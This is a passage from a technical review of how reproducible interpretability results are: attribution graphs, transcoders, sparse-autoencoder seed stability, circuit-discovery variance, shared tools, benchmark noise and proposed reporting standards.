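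$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top}J^{\ell\to\ell_t}\,W_{enc,t}$$

Here a_s is the strength of s, and J is the frozen network's linear map from the place where s writes to the place where t reads. If s has strength 2 and the rest of the formula comes to 0.5, the edge is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the only other edge into t is −0.4, the pre-activation of t is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

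The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the team prunes it. They estimate each node's influence on the output along all paths, keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of that influence, and then keep the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. These thresholds, which the team calls arbitrary, typically leave a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and test their interpretation by changing feature strengths.

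Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph cannot show why a head attended to a particular token. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options, but it did not show why the model selected 1945.

### What outsiders could not rerun

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the original analyses, because the 18-layer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku and their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are closed. The CLTs had up to 10 million and 30 million features, respectively, and the one for Haiku was trained on a private mix of pretraining and finetuning data. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) add in *CLT-Forge* that Anthropic has not released its training framework.

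Ameisen and colleagues published the equations, the starting distributions for the weights, approximate token counts (3 billion and 16 billion for the largest runs), pseudocode for pruning, and the code for their graph viewer. Another laboratory could therefore rebuild the method and look for the same kinds of mechanism in an open model, but could not check any particular graph.

Two months later, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released an open-source library for making the graphs. They worked with Decode Research, the group behind the website Neuronpedia, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

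### The joint replication of August 2025

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published their combined results on Neuronpedia in August 2025. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) reports that four teams divided the training and testing of eleven types of transcoder. By then the graph method had three implementations. The fellows' library, circuit-tracer, covered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 4B. EleutherAI had written its own library, Attribute, and Goodfire had an internal version that it used on GPT-2.

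The groups said they had reproduced many of the original findings. Their graphs generally made sense but had some gaps and uninterpretable parts. The mechanisms were often less interesting than those in Haiku because the models were smaller.

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe two of these replications on Gemma 2 2B. Given "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin", and the graph contains features for Texas between Dallas and the answer, as Anthropic had found in its own models. When the team reversed and amplified the Texas features and boosted features for California, the top answer changed from Austin (44%) to Sacramento (30%). The second prompt was a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport. The graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish, and suppressing the Spanish features made the model continue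 in English.

These are good replications of the general claims, since the language model and the transcoders were new and the interventions worked. They are less independent than they might seem, because Ameisen and Lindsey also co-wrote the circuit-tracer paper. The researchers also knew which steps to look for when they labelled the features by hand.

Agreement between these groups could also come from their shared method. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead show "lookup table" features that each respond to certain combinations of inputs. The joint authors conclude that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry. Every laboratory that uses sparse transcoders could therefore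 find the same lookup tables and miss the helix.

The clearest disagreement is about shuffling activations before training. Ameisen and colleagues found that a CLT performed significantly worse without shuffling. The joint post says that training without any shuffling was less stable but made little difference to the final result. It suggests that shuffling matters less with large batches, which might explain the conflict. Similar performance doesn't mean that the features are the same, as Ghosh's experiments with SAEs showed.

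Adding a direct linear connection to a per-layer transcoder gave no significant benefit on GPT-2 but seemed to help somewhat on Llama.

### Goodfire's test on a known circuit

GPT-2's greater-than circuit is a useful test because researchers had worked out much of it without transcoders. After "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien identified MLP neurons that raise the scores of years later than the input year and lower those of earlier ones.

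Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT with 49,152 features in each of GPT-2's 12 layers and used its own code to build and prune graphs. It made a graph for the 1711 prompt, picked the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers, and then measured how each feature changed the score of every possible answer for every input year.

As in the earlier work, the graph traced information from the input year to the final token, mostly through late layers, and its most influential features favoured larger numbers. The researchers found these features without the laborious experiments of the original study.

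The details matched less well. The strongest feature for the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, whatever the input year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another feature had an effect only for input years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. One feature promoted even answers after odd years, which has no clear counterpart in the 2023 study. Another, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

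Part of the mismatch may come from using one prompt. The 2023 study averaged over many prompts, which would largely hide a feature that works only for 1711. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct effect on the output by itself, although the features interact. Selecting features over all the input years would show how much of the mismatch remains. For now, Goodfire's study is good evidence that a CLT can find features relevant to a known task, but weaker evidence that its graph shows the mechanism that the neurons implement.

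If many features are this narrow, graphs for neighbouring prompts will share few nodes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) looks for a shared core in graphs that trace how a model encodes a concept instead of how it picks the next token. Across 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the concept's strength appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random features. This supports the idea of a core, but random features are a weak baseline because each one fires on few prompts.

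### How the transcoder shapes the graph

Researchers compare graphs mainly by how much influence comes from error terms, which have no incoming edges and so can't be traced back further. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens instead of error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt without reaching an error term.

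Using one transcoder per layer instead of a CLT barely changes the completeness score but can greatly lower the replacement score. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, switching from the CLT to per-layer transcoders lowered completeness from 0.80 to 0.78 and replacement from 0.61 to 0.37. Path length probably explains most of the gap. If every node gets 80% of its input from features and tokens, a two-step path keeps 64% of the influence and a four-step path keeps 41%. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

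A shorter path can also be less accurate. On the prompt about capitals, the per-layer graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT merged into features at layer 1. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the CLT graph did not show this. If the model works that way, the CLT graph describes the mechanism less accurately despite its better score. When the team changed features in the CLT's error-corrected copy and in the real model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew over further layers.

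The sparsity rule matters too. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained four CLTs on Qwen3 8B, each with 32,768 features per layer, and scored their graphs on the same 100 prompts:

| Sparsity rule | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Dead features | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
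| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 3.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The scores are fairly close, but the rules distribute active features very differently across layers. TopK within each layer activates ten features at each of the 36 layers. TopK across layers activates about 14 at layer 16 and fewer than one, on average, at the last layer. With JumpReLU, the number per layer ranges from about 1 to 28. Claims that middle layers contribute most, like those in Mahale's study, could therefore partly reflect the sparsity rule.

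JumpReLU did poorly here, although the joint replication had found it the best rule for CLTs. Tuning is a likely reason, because Zhuo's JumpReLU CLT missed its target of 360 active features and lost many features during training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a similar conflict over whether transcoders are better than SAEs. One team found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, while the Gemma Scope team found them worse at six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Researchers may simply tune their own method more carefully.

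TopK also makes a graph's edges less reliable as predictions, because they are calculated as if an intervention leaves the same features active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this with SAEs at neighbouring layers of Pythia models. Removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. On a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change, the graph's median error was 0.79 for a TopK pair and 0.075 for a ReLU pair at the same layers. Updating the set of active features lowered the TopK error to 0.13. But in a test on subject–verb agreement with another TopK pair, the updated graph predicted the effect on the model's output less accurately than the ordinary graph did. TopK transcoders choose their features the same way, so they may well have this problem too.

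Wider CLTs have smaller error terms, but their features are more specific. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that fired on all of them. Two laboratories with CLTs of different widths could therefore represent the same step with different numbers of nodes. Grouping the nodes by hand makes the graphs look more alike, but the laboratories might group them differently.

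In the worst case, error terms hide the whole mechanism. For a garbled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes at the prompt's tokens were errors, so the team could not trace where Haiku's refusal came from. The joint authors tried to improve a GPT-2 transcoder by training it further on the model's final output. This brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705, so which transcoder is better can depend on the measure.

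### Pruning thresholds and CIRCUS

Even with a fixed transcoder, the pruning threshold can change the size of a graph almost ninefold. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt at four settings:

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The smallest and largest graphs differ so much in size that their Jaccard index can be at most 0.11. Settings also vary between groups. Ameisen's team keeps about 98% of edge influence, an example in the circuit-tracer paper keeps 95%, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) starts with only the 7,500 most influential features. The joint authors recommend training transcoders with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

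*CIRCUS* (Parekh, March 2026) prunes one graph at several settings and keeps the edges that survive at every setting. Each edge gets a stability score, the share of settings that keep it. Parekh combines strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and the reverse, because if each setting were just stricter than the last, the consensus would be the strictest graph.

With nine such settings on public CLTs, the graphs for one prompt had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.35 on Llama 3.2 1B. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the set of edges kept under any setting, but they retained 81% of the total edge weight on Gemma and 89% on Llama. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer. This shifted the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random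 nodes and 1.6 for nodes of similar influence.

So the consensus finds nodes that matter, but its advantage over simpler choices is less clear. On Gemma, it retained more weight than the same number of randomly chosen edges for only 37 of 50 prompts. The best single setting for each prompt beat it on 44 of 50, although an analyst would not know that setting in advance. An edge in the consensus must survive both the strictest node threshold and the strictest edge threshold, so a single run with those two thresholds might give nearly the same circuit.

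CIRCUS adds about 5% to the time needed for one graph. But it varies only the pruning, so an edge with a perfect stability score could still disappear if someone retrained the transcoder.

### Tools that lower the cost

Three open-source tools now cover most of the work of making a graph:

| Tool | What it standardises | What users still choose |
|---|---|---|
| circuit-tracer | Edge calculation, pruning method, viewer and interventions | Transcoder, prompt, pruning thresholds and labels |
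| clt-training | Training of TopK CLTs without stored activations | Text, width, sparsity and seed |
| CLT-Forge | CLT training, automatic feature descriptions and a link to circuit-tracer | Text, width, sparsity, compression and seed |

Hanna and colleagues designed circuit-tracer to work with transcoders from any training library and with models of up to 14 billion parameters. It runs on a free Google Colab machine for Gemma 2 2B. Its URLs store the selected nodes and their groupings, so a second researcher can open the same labelled circuit and repeat the interventions. By August 2025, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. In 2026, Neuronpedia announced that circuit-tracer could also use TopK transcoders. That year it also launched a separate tool, from the group OpenMOSS, that traces attention as well.

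EleutherAI built clt-training for researchers with few GPUs. It computes activations as it needs them, which saves storage but rules out shuffling them. Anyone who uses it therefore relies on the joint authors' finding that shuffling matters little.

CLT-Forge, released in March 2026, can store the activations instead. For Llama 3.2 1B, compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Storing numbers in 8 bits introduces an error of 12.5%, and training with and without compression would show whether this changes the features. Draye's team reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95, in line with earlier CLTs, which is good evidence that the software works.

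### Graphs from different seeds

No published study seems to have compared attribution graphs from transcoders that differ only in their seed. Public releases don't allow a clean comparison either. Hanna's team released two sets of CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, for example, but they have different widths.

Li's experiments with SAEs come closest to replicating attribution graphs across laboratories. Li trained TopK SAEs at two neighbouring layers of Pythia 70M with six seeds, and calculated how strongly each feature at the first layer affects each feature at the second. Li then scored how much of one seed's graph of these effects could be rebuilt from another's, where 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than an empty graph.

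Pairing features one to one gave a score of 0.22. Writing each feature as a mixture of a few features from the other seed raised it to 0.57, so much of the structure was present in both graphs but divided differently among features. For the features active on a given token, the score was 0.85. It fell to 0.47 when the mixtures could use only features active in the other graph, which are normally the only ones an attribution graph shows. Most of the loss came from excluding features just below the TopK cut-off. Restoring the tenth of inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. Changing only the order of the training data caused almost as large a drop as changing the seed.

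Two attribution graphs could therefore describe much the same connections but look very different when compared node by node. Li's exact scores may not apply to CLTs, because Li studied SAEs at one pair of layers, without error terms, pruning or hand-made groups.

A direct test of replication is now practical. CLT-Forge trained a GPT-2 CLT in about five hours on eight H100 GPUs, so training with five seeds would take roughly 200 GPU-hours. Circuit-tracer could then build every graph with the same thresholds. Researchers would need to label each graph's features without knowing which steps the other graphs contain, because grouping features by hand could otherwise hide differences. They could then check whether the graphs lead to the same explanation and whether the same interventions work.

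## Shared tools, benchmarks and reporting rules

Researchers who download the same trained dictionary avoid disagreements caused by differences in random seed, training text, sparsity rule or width. If one reports that feature 500 fires on legal citations, another can check that same feature. But they agree partly because they share one training run, and many papers could describe the feature without testing whether a second run would have found it.

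### Released dictionaries

Google DeepMind's original Gemma Scope covers the Gemma 2 models. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has JumpReLU SAEs and skip-transcoders (which add a direct linear path from input to output) for every layer, along with dictionaries that span several layers. The team also fine-tuned a version of each base-model SAE for the chat model, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Researchers can compare the two versions to see how chat training changed a feature. But the chat version started from the base version, so some of the similarity between them may come from that shared starting point. The shared seed in the original Gemma Scope creates a similar risk.

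Llama Scope is a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used such collections to test published feature labels across languages and scripts, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. It repeated the main analyses on two smaller Gemma 3 models and on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, and it also tried other SAE widths and sparsity levels. The general pattern held each time. The Llama check involves a separate training run, so the general finding doesn't depend on one seed, but the check can't show whether any particular Gemma feature would reappear if the Gemma SAEs were retrained.

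Naming the collection is not enough to identify a dictionary. That study used SAEs with 10 to 20 active features per token, while *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used Gemma Scope's "canonical" SAEs, meaning only the recommended defaults, which have about 100. Gemma Scope had no such default for transcoders, so the second study picked them by hand. In the first eleven layers, their average number of active features ranges from 70 to 115.

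Gemma Scope's SAEs differ in training length as well as width. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that the SAEs with about 16,000 features were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with about 32,000 to 524,000 on 8 billion, and those with a million on 16 billion. If a feature appears only in the widest SAE, the extra training could be the reason.

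Users also inherit the flaws of a released dictionary. Delisle and Tan found that in Gemma Scope 2, the share of variance left unexplained is about 2.1 times as high outside the dominant direction as it is overall. Every study that relies on the overall figure will overestimate reconstruction quality in the same way.

More releases appeared in 2026, including TopK transcoders from Meta. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) released its own TopK transcoders under the permissive MIT licence and lists the licence terms for the other transcoders it used. The researchers used one set of cross-layer transcoders with the author's permission, so a laboratory repeating the work may also need permission.

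Few SAE releases include several seeds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) is an exception, with four published variants of a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B, each trained with three seeds. Those SAEs were trained on only 300 million tokens, but anyone can use them to check whether a feature recurs across seeds without training new ones.

### Training libraries and remote models

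Researchers who train their own SAEs mostly use one of three libraries. SAELens can also load many released SAEs. Song and colleagues used dictionary_learning, as did the SAEBench team, whose test suite Gerasimov's team used on its pooled SAEs. EleutherAI's sparsify trains TopK SAEs by default and computes activations as it needs them, whereas the other two libraries draw from a buffer of mixed activations. Two laboratories that use different libraries with default settings could therefore differ in both the sparsity rule and the order of the data.

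A shared library removes differences in code, but users still choose the settings, and defaults can change between versions. A shared library can also spread mistakes. The discovery objective that crashed in Mahale's grid failed visibly, but an error that produced plausible numbers could affect every study that used the library, and those studies would still agree with one another.

Many laboratories can't run the largest open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts these models on shared servers, and researchers write experiments and submit them with its NNsight library. Everyone then works with the same copy of the model, which removes differences in hardware and precision as long as the service doesn't change its setup. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists a collaboration with NDIF in January 2026 and Neuronpedia's own "standardized" interpretability engine in August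 2026.

### Hosted features and their labels

Neuronpedia gives each hosted feature an address made up of a model, a source and an index. One source on its *Gemma-3-27B* page is "16-gemmascope-2-res-16k", which identifies the layer, the residual stream and the width. If a paper cites the full address, readers can see the same label and example texts as its authors. The source name doesn't include the sparsity, so the paper should give that separately.

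Shared labels don't show how much they depend on the model and instructions used to produce them. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe labelling the neurons of a model that OpenAI trained only on Python code. Existing methods gave vague labels such as "snippets of code". Neuronpedia wrote a new method for Python, which gave more specific labels such as "for loop and its iterable". It also had to remove words from the example code that the model had never seen in training. A researcher who saw only the first labels might have concluded that the neurons did nothing specific.

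### CircuitKIT and the replication harness

Circuit researchers have mostly published separate code for each method. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that each repository has its own fixed way of switching components off, and that this choice can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. NNsight doesn't solve this because it has no standard way of defining tasks or testing circuits.

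The CircuitKIT library appeared in July 2026 and brings together thirteen circuit discovery algorithms. Each saves its results in a shared format, CircuitScores, which records the model, task, algorithm, settings and a score for every component. Researchers can then run the same six tests on circuits from different algorithms. The library can also build pairs of clean and corrupted prompts from a user's own data, and two of its algorithms need only the clean prompts.

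CircuitKIT removes differences in file formats and test code, and it makes differences in settings visible. However, the team tested six of its algorithms on four model families and the other seven only on the indirect object task in GPT-2.

Seth and colleagues also report that EAP and its variants give highly stable circuits when the data are resampled, which seems to contradict Méloux and colleagues. The results may differ because CircuitKIT scores whole components or neurons, whereas Méloux's team compared edges. Other studies have found that circuits share more components than edges.

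MechInterp-Replication, a test version of a tool by Zach Goldfine, helps people repeat published studies on other models. A user asks a coding agent such as Claude Code to replicate a paper, and the tool gives the results a standard structure. According to Lin and colleagues, the first attempt was a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, using six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Such replications can show whether a general claim holds beyond the original model. But agents of the same kind may fill gaps in a paper's methods in the same way, so ten replications could amount to fewer than ten independent checks. Neuronpedia would like to see the tool's replications compared with replications by people, which would help show how serious this problem is.

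### What SAEBench measures

A shared benchmark lets researchers compare SAEs on the same tests. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies eight metrics to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. The metrics go beyond reconstruction and sparsity because improvements on those two didn't reliably carry over to practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, reconstructed activations slightly less well but were much better at separating concepts.

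The last column below, taken from Chanin's audit, gives the smallest difference in score between two SAEs that is unlikely to be noise if each is scored once. A dash marks metrics that this part of the audit did not cover.

| Metric | What it tests | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations | – |
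| Automatic interpretation | Whether a written description predicts which texts activate a feature | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can detect a known concept, such as sentiment | 0.035 (one feature) |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still links Paris with French | 0.004 (combined score) |
| Absorption | How often specific features take over part of a general feature's job | – |
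| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes biology knowledge and spares other knowledge | – |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender | 0.031 (10 features) |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one concept's features disrupts its classifier and spares the others | 0.083 (50 features) |

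None of these metrics tests whether features recur across seeds. Two dictionaries could get the same score on all eight with largely different features.

### How noisy the scores are

Karvonen's team required every metric to be deterministic, meaning that the same run always gives the same score. Chanin kept the SAE fixed and changed the seed of the evaluation, which affects choices such as which features the test samples. Five such runs on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features gave a standard deviation s for each metric. The smallest reliable difference between two single scores is then

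$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,4}\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and the factor t, about 2.78, allows for having only five runs.

These limits affect how to read the earlier comparison of pooled and ordinary SAEs. Gerasimov's pooled SAE gained 0.032 on automatic interpretation, twice the limit. It gained 0.017 on sparse probing and lost 0.011 on SCR and 0.017 on TPP, all below the limits. If the noise on GPT-2 is similar and the team scored each SAE once, the apparent losses on the two intervention tests could be due to chance.

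Chanin also tracked scores on four SAEs as they trained for 1.5 billion tokens. SCR and TPP declined as training went on when the test removed 500 features, and on both BatchTopK SAEs, SCR fell even when the test removed only 10. Chanin treats this as a sign that the metrics are faulty, since a trained SAE should be better than an untrained one. That is reasonable for a decline over a whole run, but a late decline could sometimes mean that the SAE itself got worse, because longer training also increases absorption.

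The three-seed Matryoshka set was a harder test because its four variants were similar. Only 7 of 34 metrics could reliably distinguish differences between the variants from noise. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the others were RAVEL's combined score and two versions of sae-probes, a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. On several other metrics, including SCR with 5 or 10 features, a different variant scored best with each training seed, so a developer who trained each variant once would have chosen a winner largely by luck.

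### Testing against 16,000 known features

Even a precise score can measure the wrong thing, and with a real language model nobody knows the correct features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. Each activation is a weighted sum of the active features plus a constant vector:

$$a=\sum_{i=1}^{16384}c_i d_i+b$$

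The strength c is zero for inactive features, and about 34 features are active at a time. The most common features are active up to 40% of the time, and the rarest about 0.05%.

Simpler synthetic tests often use independent features. Here, 10,880 of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does. At most one child of each parent can fire at a time, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. Weak correlations also link features outside these family relationships.

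The researchers recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 features, because real SAEs probably have fewer features than the language model does. Training takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. One score measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones. Another, F1, measures how well each learned feature's firing matches that of its closest true feature, penalising both misses and false alarms.

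Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, but their F1 peaked at about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the same activations, so the activations contained enough information to do better. Since every true feature is a straight direction, curved concepts can't explain the shortfall. The SAEs' small width may explain some of it, because an SAE with a quarter as many features as the data can lower its training loss by mixing them.

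The benchmark results were further evidence that reconstruction can be a misleading measure of SAE quality. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed their inputs best but recovered the benchmark's features poorly. When the researchers packed those features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but learned worse features.

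For most SAE types, SynthSAEBench scores barely varied across five training seeds, which makes the benchmark a precise way to compare methods. But the seeds didn't necessarily find the same features, since two runs could recover different parts of the 16,384 and score equally well. Song's team ranked Matryoshka SAEs among the less repeatable types on real models, so a benchmark of feature quality can't replace a comparison between seeds. Reporting PW-MCC for the same synthetic runs would show how often feature quality and consistency between seeds diverge.

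Chanin used this synthetic model to check SAEBench itself, with 35 SAEs of five types. Sparse probing scores tracked the SAEs' match to the true directions fairly well. On concepts that combined features inside and outside the SAE's expected range, the rank correlation was 0.55 when the probe used one feature and 0.82 when it used 16. However, the scores did not separate good SAEs well. When the probe used 16 features on simple concepts, nearly all trained SAEs scored above 0.99, although their match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

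TPP with 10 features had almost no correlation with the true match (−0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 features but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse with 500. Even with 10 features, an artificial SAE with perfect features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. These results are stronger evidence against SCR than the decline in its scores during training, because the true features are known here. Chanin recommends avoiding both metrics.

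The synthetic test couldn't cover automatic interpretation or RAVEL, which need real text. It also assumes that concepts are linear directions, and nobody knows how many features or how much correlation would be realistic. Researchers could also overfit to its single public set of features. Lin and colleagues mention that Chanin has already had Claude try to improve SAEs using the test, without supervision. Repeating the test with newly generated features would reduce the risk of overfitting.

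### Three rules for reporting

The proposed reporting rules cover different sources of variation:

| Proposal | What researchers vary | What they report | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | SAE seed, in two or three runs | PW-MCC, next to reconstruction and sparsity | Text, settings and language model |
| Méloux and colleagues | Sample of prompts, at least 100 times | Mean Jaccard index and variation in circuit error | Discovery method, unless researchers also vary its settings |
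| Mahale | Every defensible analytic choice | Share of analyses that support the most common statement | Model and task |

Song's team found that two or three runs were enough for a stable average. So few runs can't show which individual features are stable.

Méloux's team suggests calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges each would have to share about 178 edges to reach that threshold. The team resampled eight combinations of model and task, and only GPT-2's circuits for subject–verb agreement passed. Those circuits probably have only one edge each.

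The threshold is also harder to reach for some small circuits. Two nine-edge circuits that differ by one edge each have an index of exactly 0.8, while two five-edge circuits with the same difference score 0.67. The team calls the threshold tentative. It also asks researchers to vary their settings and the strength of the corruption, and to report whether a mechanism appears only under particular choices.

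Mahale asks researchers to report the share of analyses that agree, cite a source for each option, and report how many analyses failed under each option. His own study shows that a field can't resolve disagreement just by standardising whichever choice changes circuits most. The combination of substitute value and corruption type accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, but fixing either one barely reduced disagreement between the final statements.

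Registering a plan in advance also helps address the problem of researchers trying several analyses and publishing the one that looks best. Mahale kept a dated list of departures from his plan and noted whether he made each decision before or after seeing the affected result. Readers can therefore see which choices the results could have influenced, though this doesn't make the choices correct. A script also recalculated every headline number from the raw data.

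### Cost, thresholds and usefulness

The most practical objection to extra runs is their cost. Song's team trained each Gemma 2 2B SAE with 65,536 features in under two days on one A100 GPU, so a second seed would add at most 48 GPU-hours. That is reasonable for a new SAE method or a dictionary that hundreds of people will use. For a single applied study, the team accepts that longer training may be a better use of the money, but wants the study to list the missing comparison between seeds as a limitation. A classifier that predicts stability from one run could help, but someone would first have to fit it to several runs.

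Resampling prompts can take little extra compute. With methods such as EAP, a researcher can save each prompt's edge scores once and recompute the average for each new sample without running the model again. For GPT-2 small, the scores for 1,000 prompts come to about 32 million numbers, or 130 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Testing the faithfulness of all 100 circuits still requires new model runs, as does resampling with a search such as ACDC.

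Varying every analytic choice takes the most compute of the three, and Mahale's grid required 1,320 searches on a small model. For a larger model, researchers could test a random selection of combinations instead, as long as they fix the selection in advance.

The thresholds are also arguably arbitrary. Nothing special happens at a cosine similarity of 0.7 or a Jaccard index of 0.8, and a pass mark gives researchers a reason to adjust their settings until they pass. Researchers can check whether a result depends on the chosen thresholds, as Mahale did by trying nine other ways of dividing circuits into "sparse", "moderate" and "distributed". The flip rate stayed between 70% and 77%. Publishing the full list of similarities would let readers make the same kind of check with any threshold.

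The deeper objection is that features can be useful without being unique. Song's team agrees that single-run features are fine for exploration, but argues that claims about causes or safety need measured stability. By that standard, the operator of the deception alarm from the first section can rely on one saved dictionary, but would need runs with other seeds before claiming that its feature is how the model represents deception.

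Stability scores could also lead researchers to neglect rare features that matter. Song and colleagues give the example of features for minority groups or low-resource languages, which may be less consistent across runs.

### A record that a paper could publish

The record below uses settings from Song's experiments on Pythia 160M, with descriptions where a researcher would need to add details:

| Item | Example entry |
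|---|---|
| Model and layer | Pythia-160m-deduped, exact revision of the weights, residual stream after layer 8, 32-bit precision |
| Text and order | Uncopyrighted version of the Pile, passages of 1,024 tokens, dataset revision, shuffling method and excluded tokens |
| Token count | 500 million, with the number of passes over the data |
| Scaling | Exact formula and constants, and whether matching uses the original or scaled space |
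| Sparsity | TopK with k = 20, plus the average measured on new text |
| Width | 16,384, plus the number of live features |
| Seeds | 42, 43 and 44, and whether each controls the starting weights, data order or both |
| Code version | Exact version of dictionary_learning and the full settings file, including batches of 2,048 and a learning rate of 0.0003 |
| Weights | Encoder and decoder for every seed, with a licence |
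| Matching rule | One-to-one, absolute decoder cosine, and how the score treats dead features |
| Chance baseline | About 0.16 for the best match among random directions, plus a run on an untrained model if possible |
| Stability | PW-MCC of 0.82, plus each feature's best cosine in every other run |

Some entries need more than one number. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* trained its selected decoders on about 50 million tokens but calculated its whitening from 500 million. A record that gave only the first number would understate how much data shaped the features. The paper also gives the exact checkpoint (step 12,207) and token count (49,999,872), so a reader can work out that each step used 4,096 tokens.

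A circuit paper would also need to publish its prompts, substitute values, metric, size threshold and per-prompt edge scores. If the circuit is made of SAE features, the paper should include the dictionary's seed, because resampling the prompts can't show how much the nodes depend on that seed.

If a laboratory can publish only one extra thing, it should publish the weights from every seed. Other researchers could then apply a stricter matching rule, leave out dead features or test whether matched features have the same effects. They can't do any of this with just an average score. Each Pythia SAE in this example takes up only about 50 megabytes at 16-bit precision.
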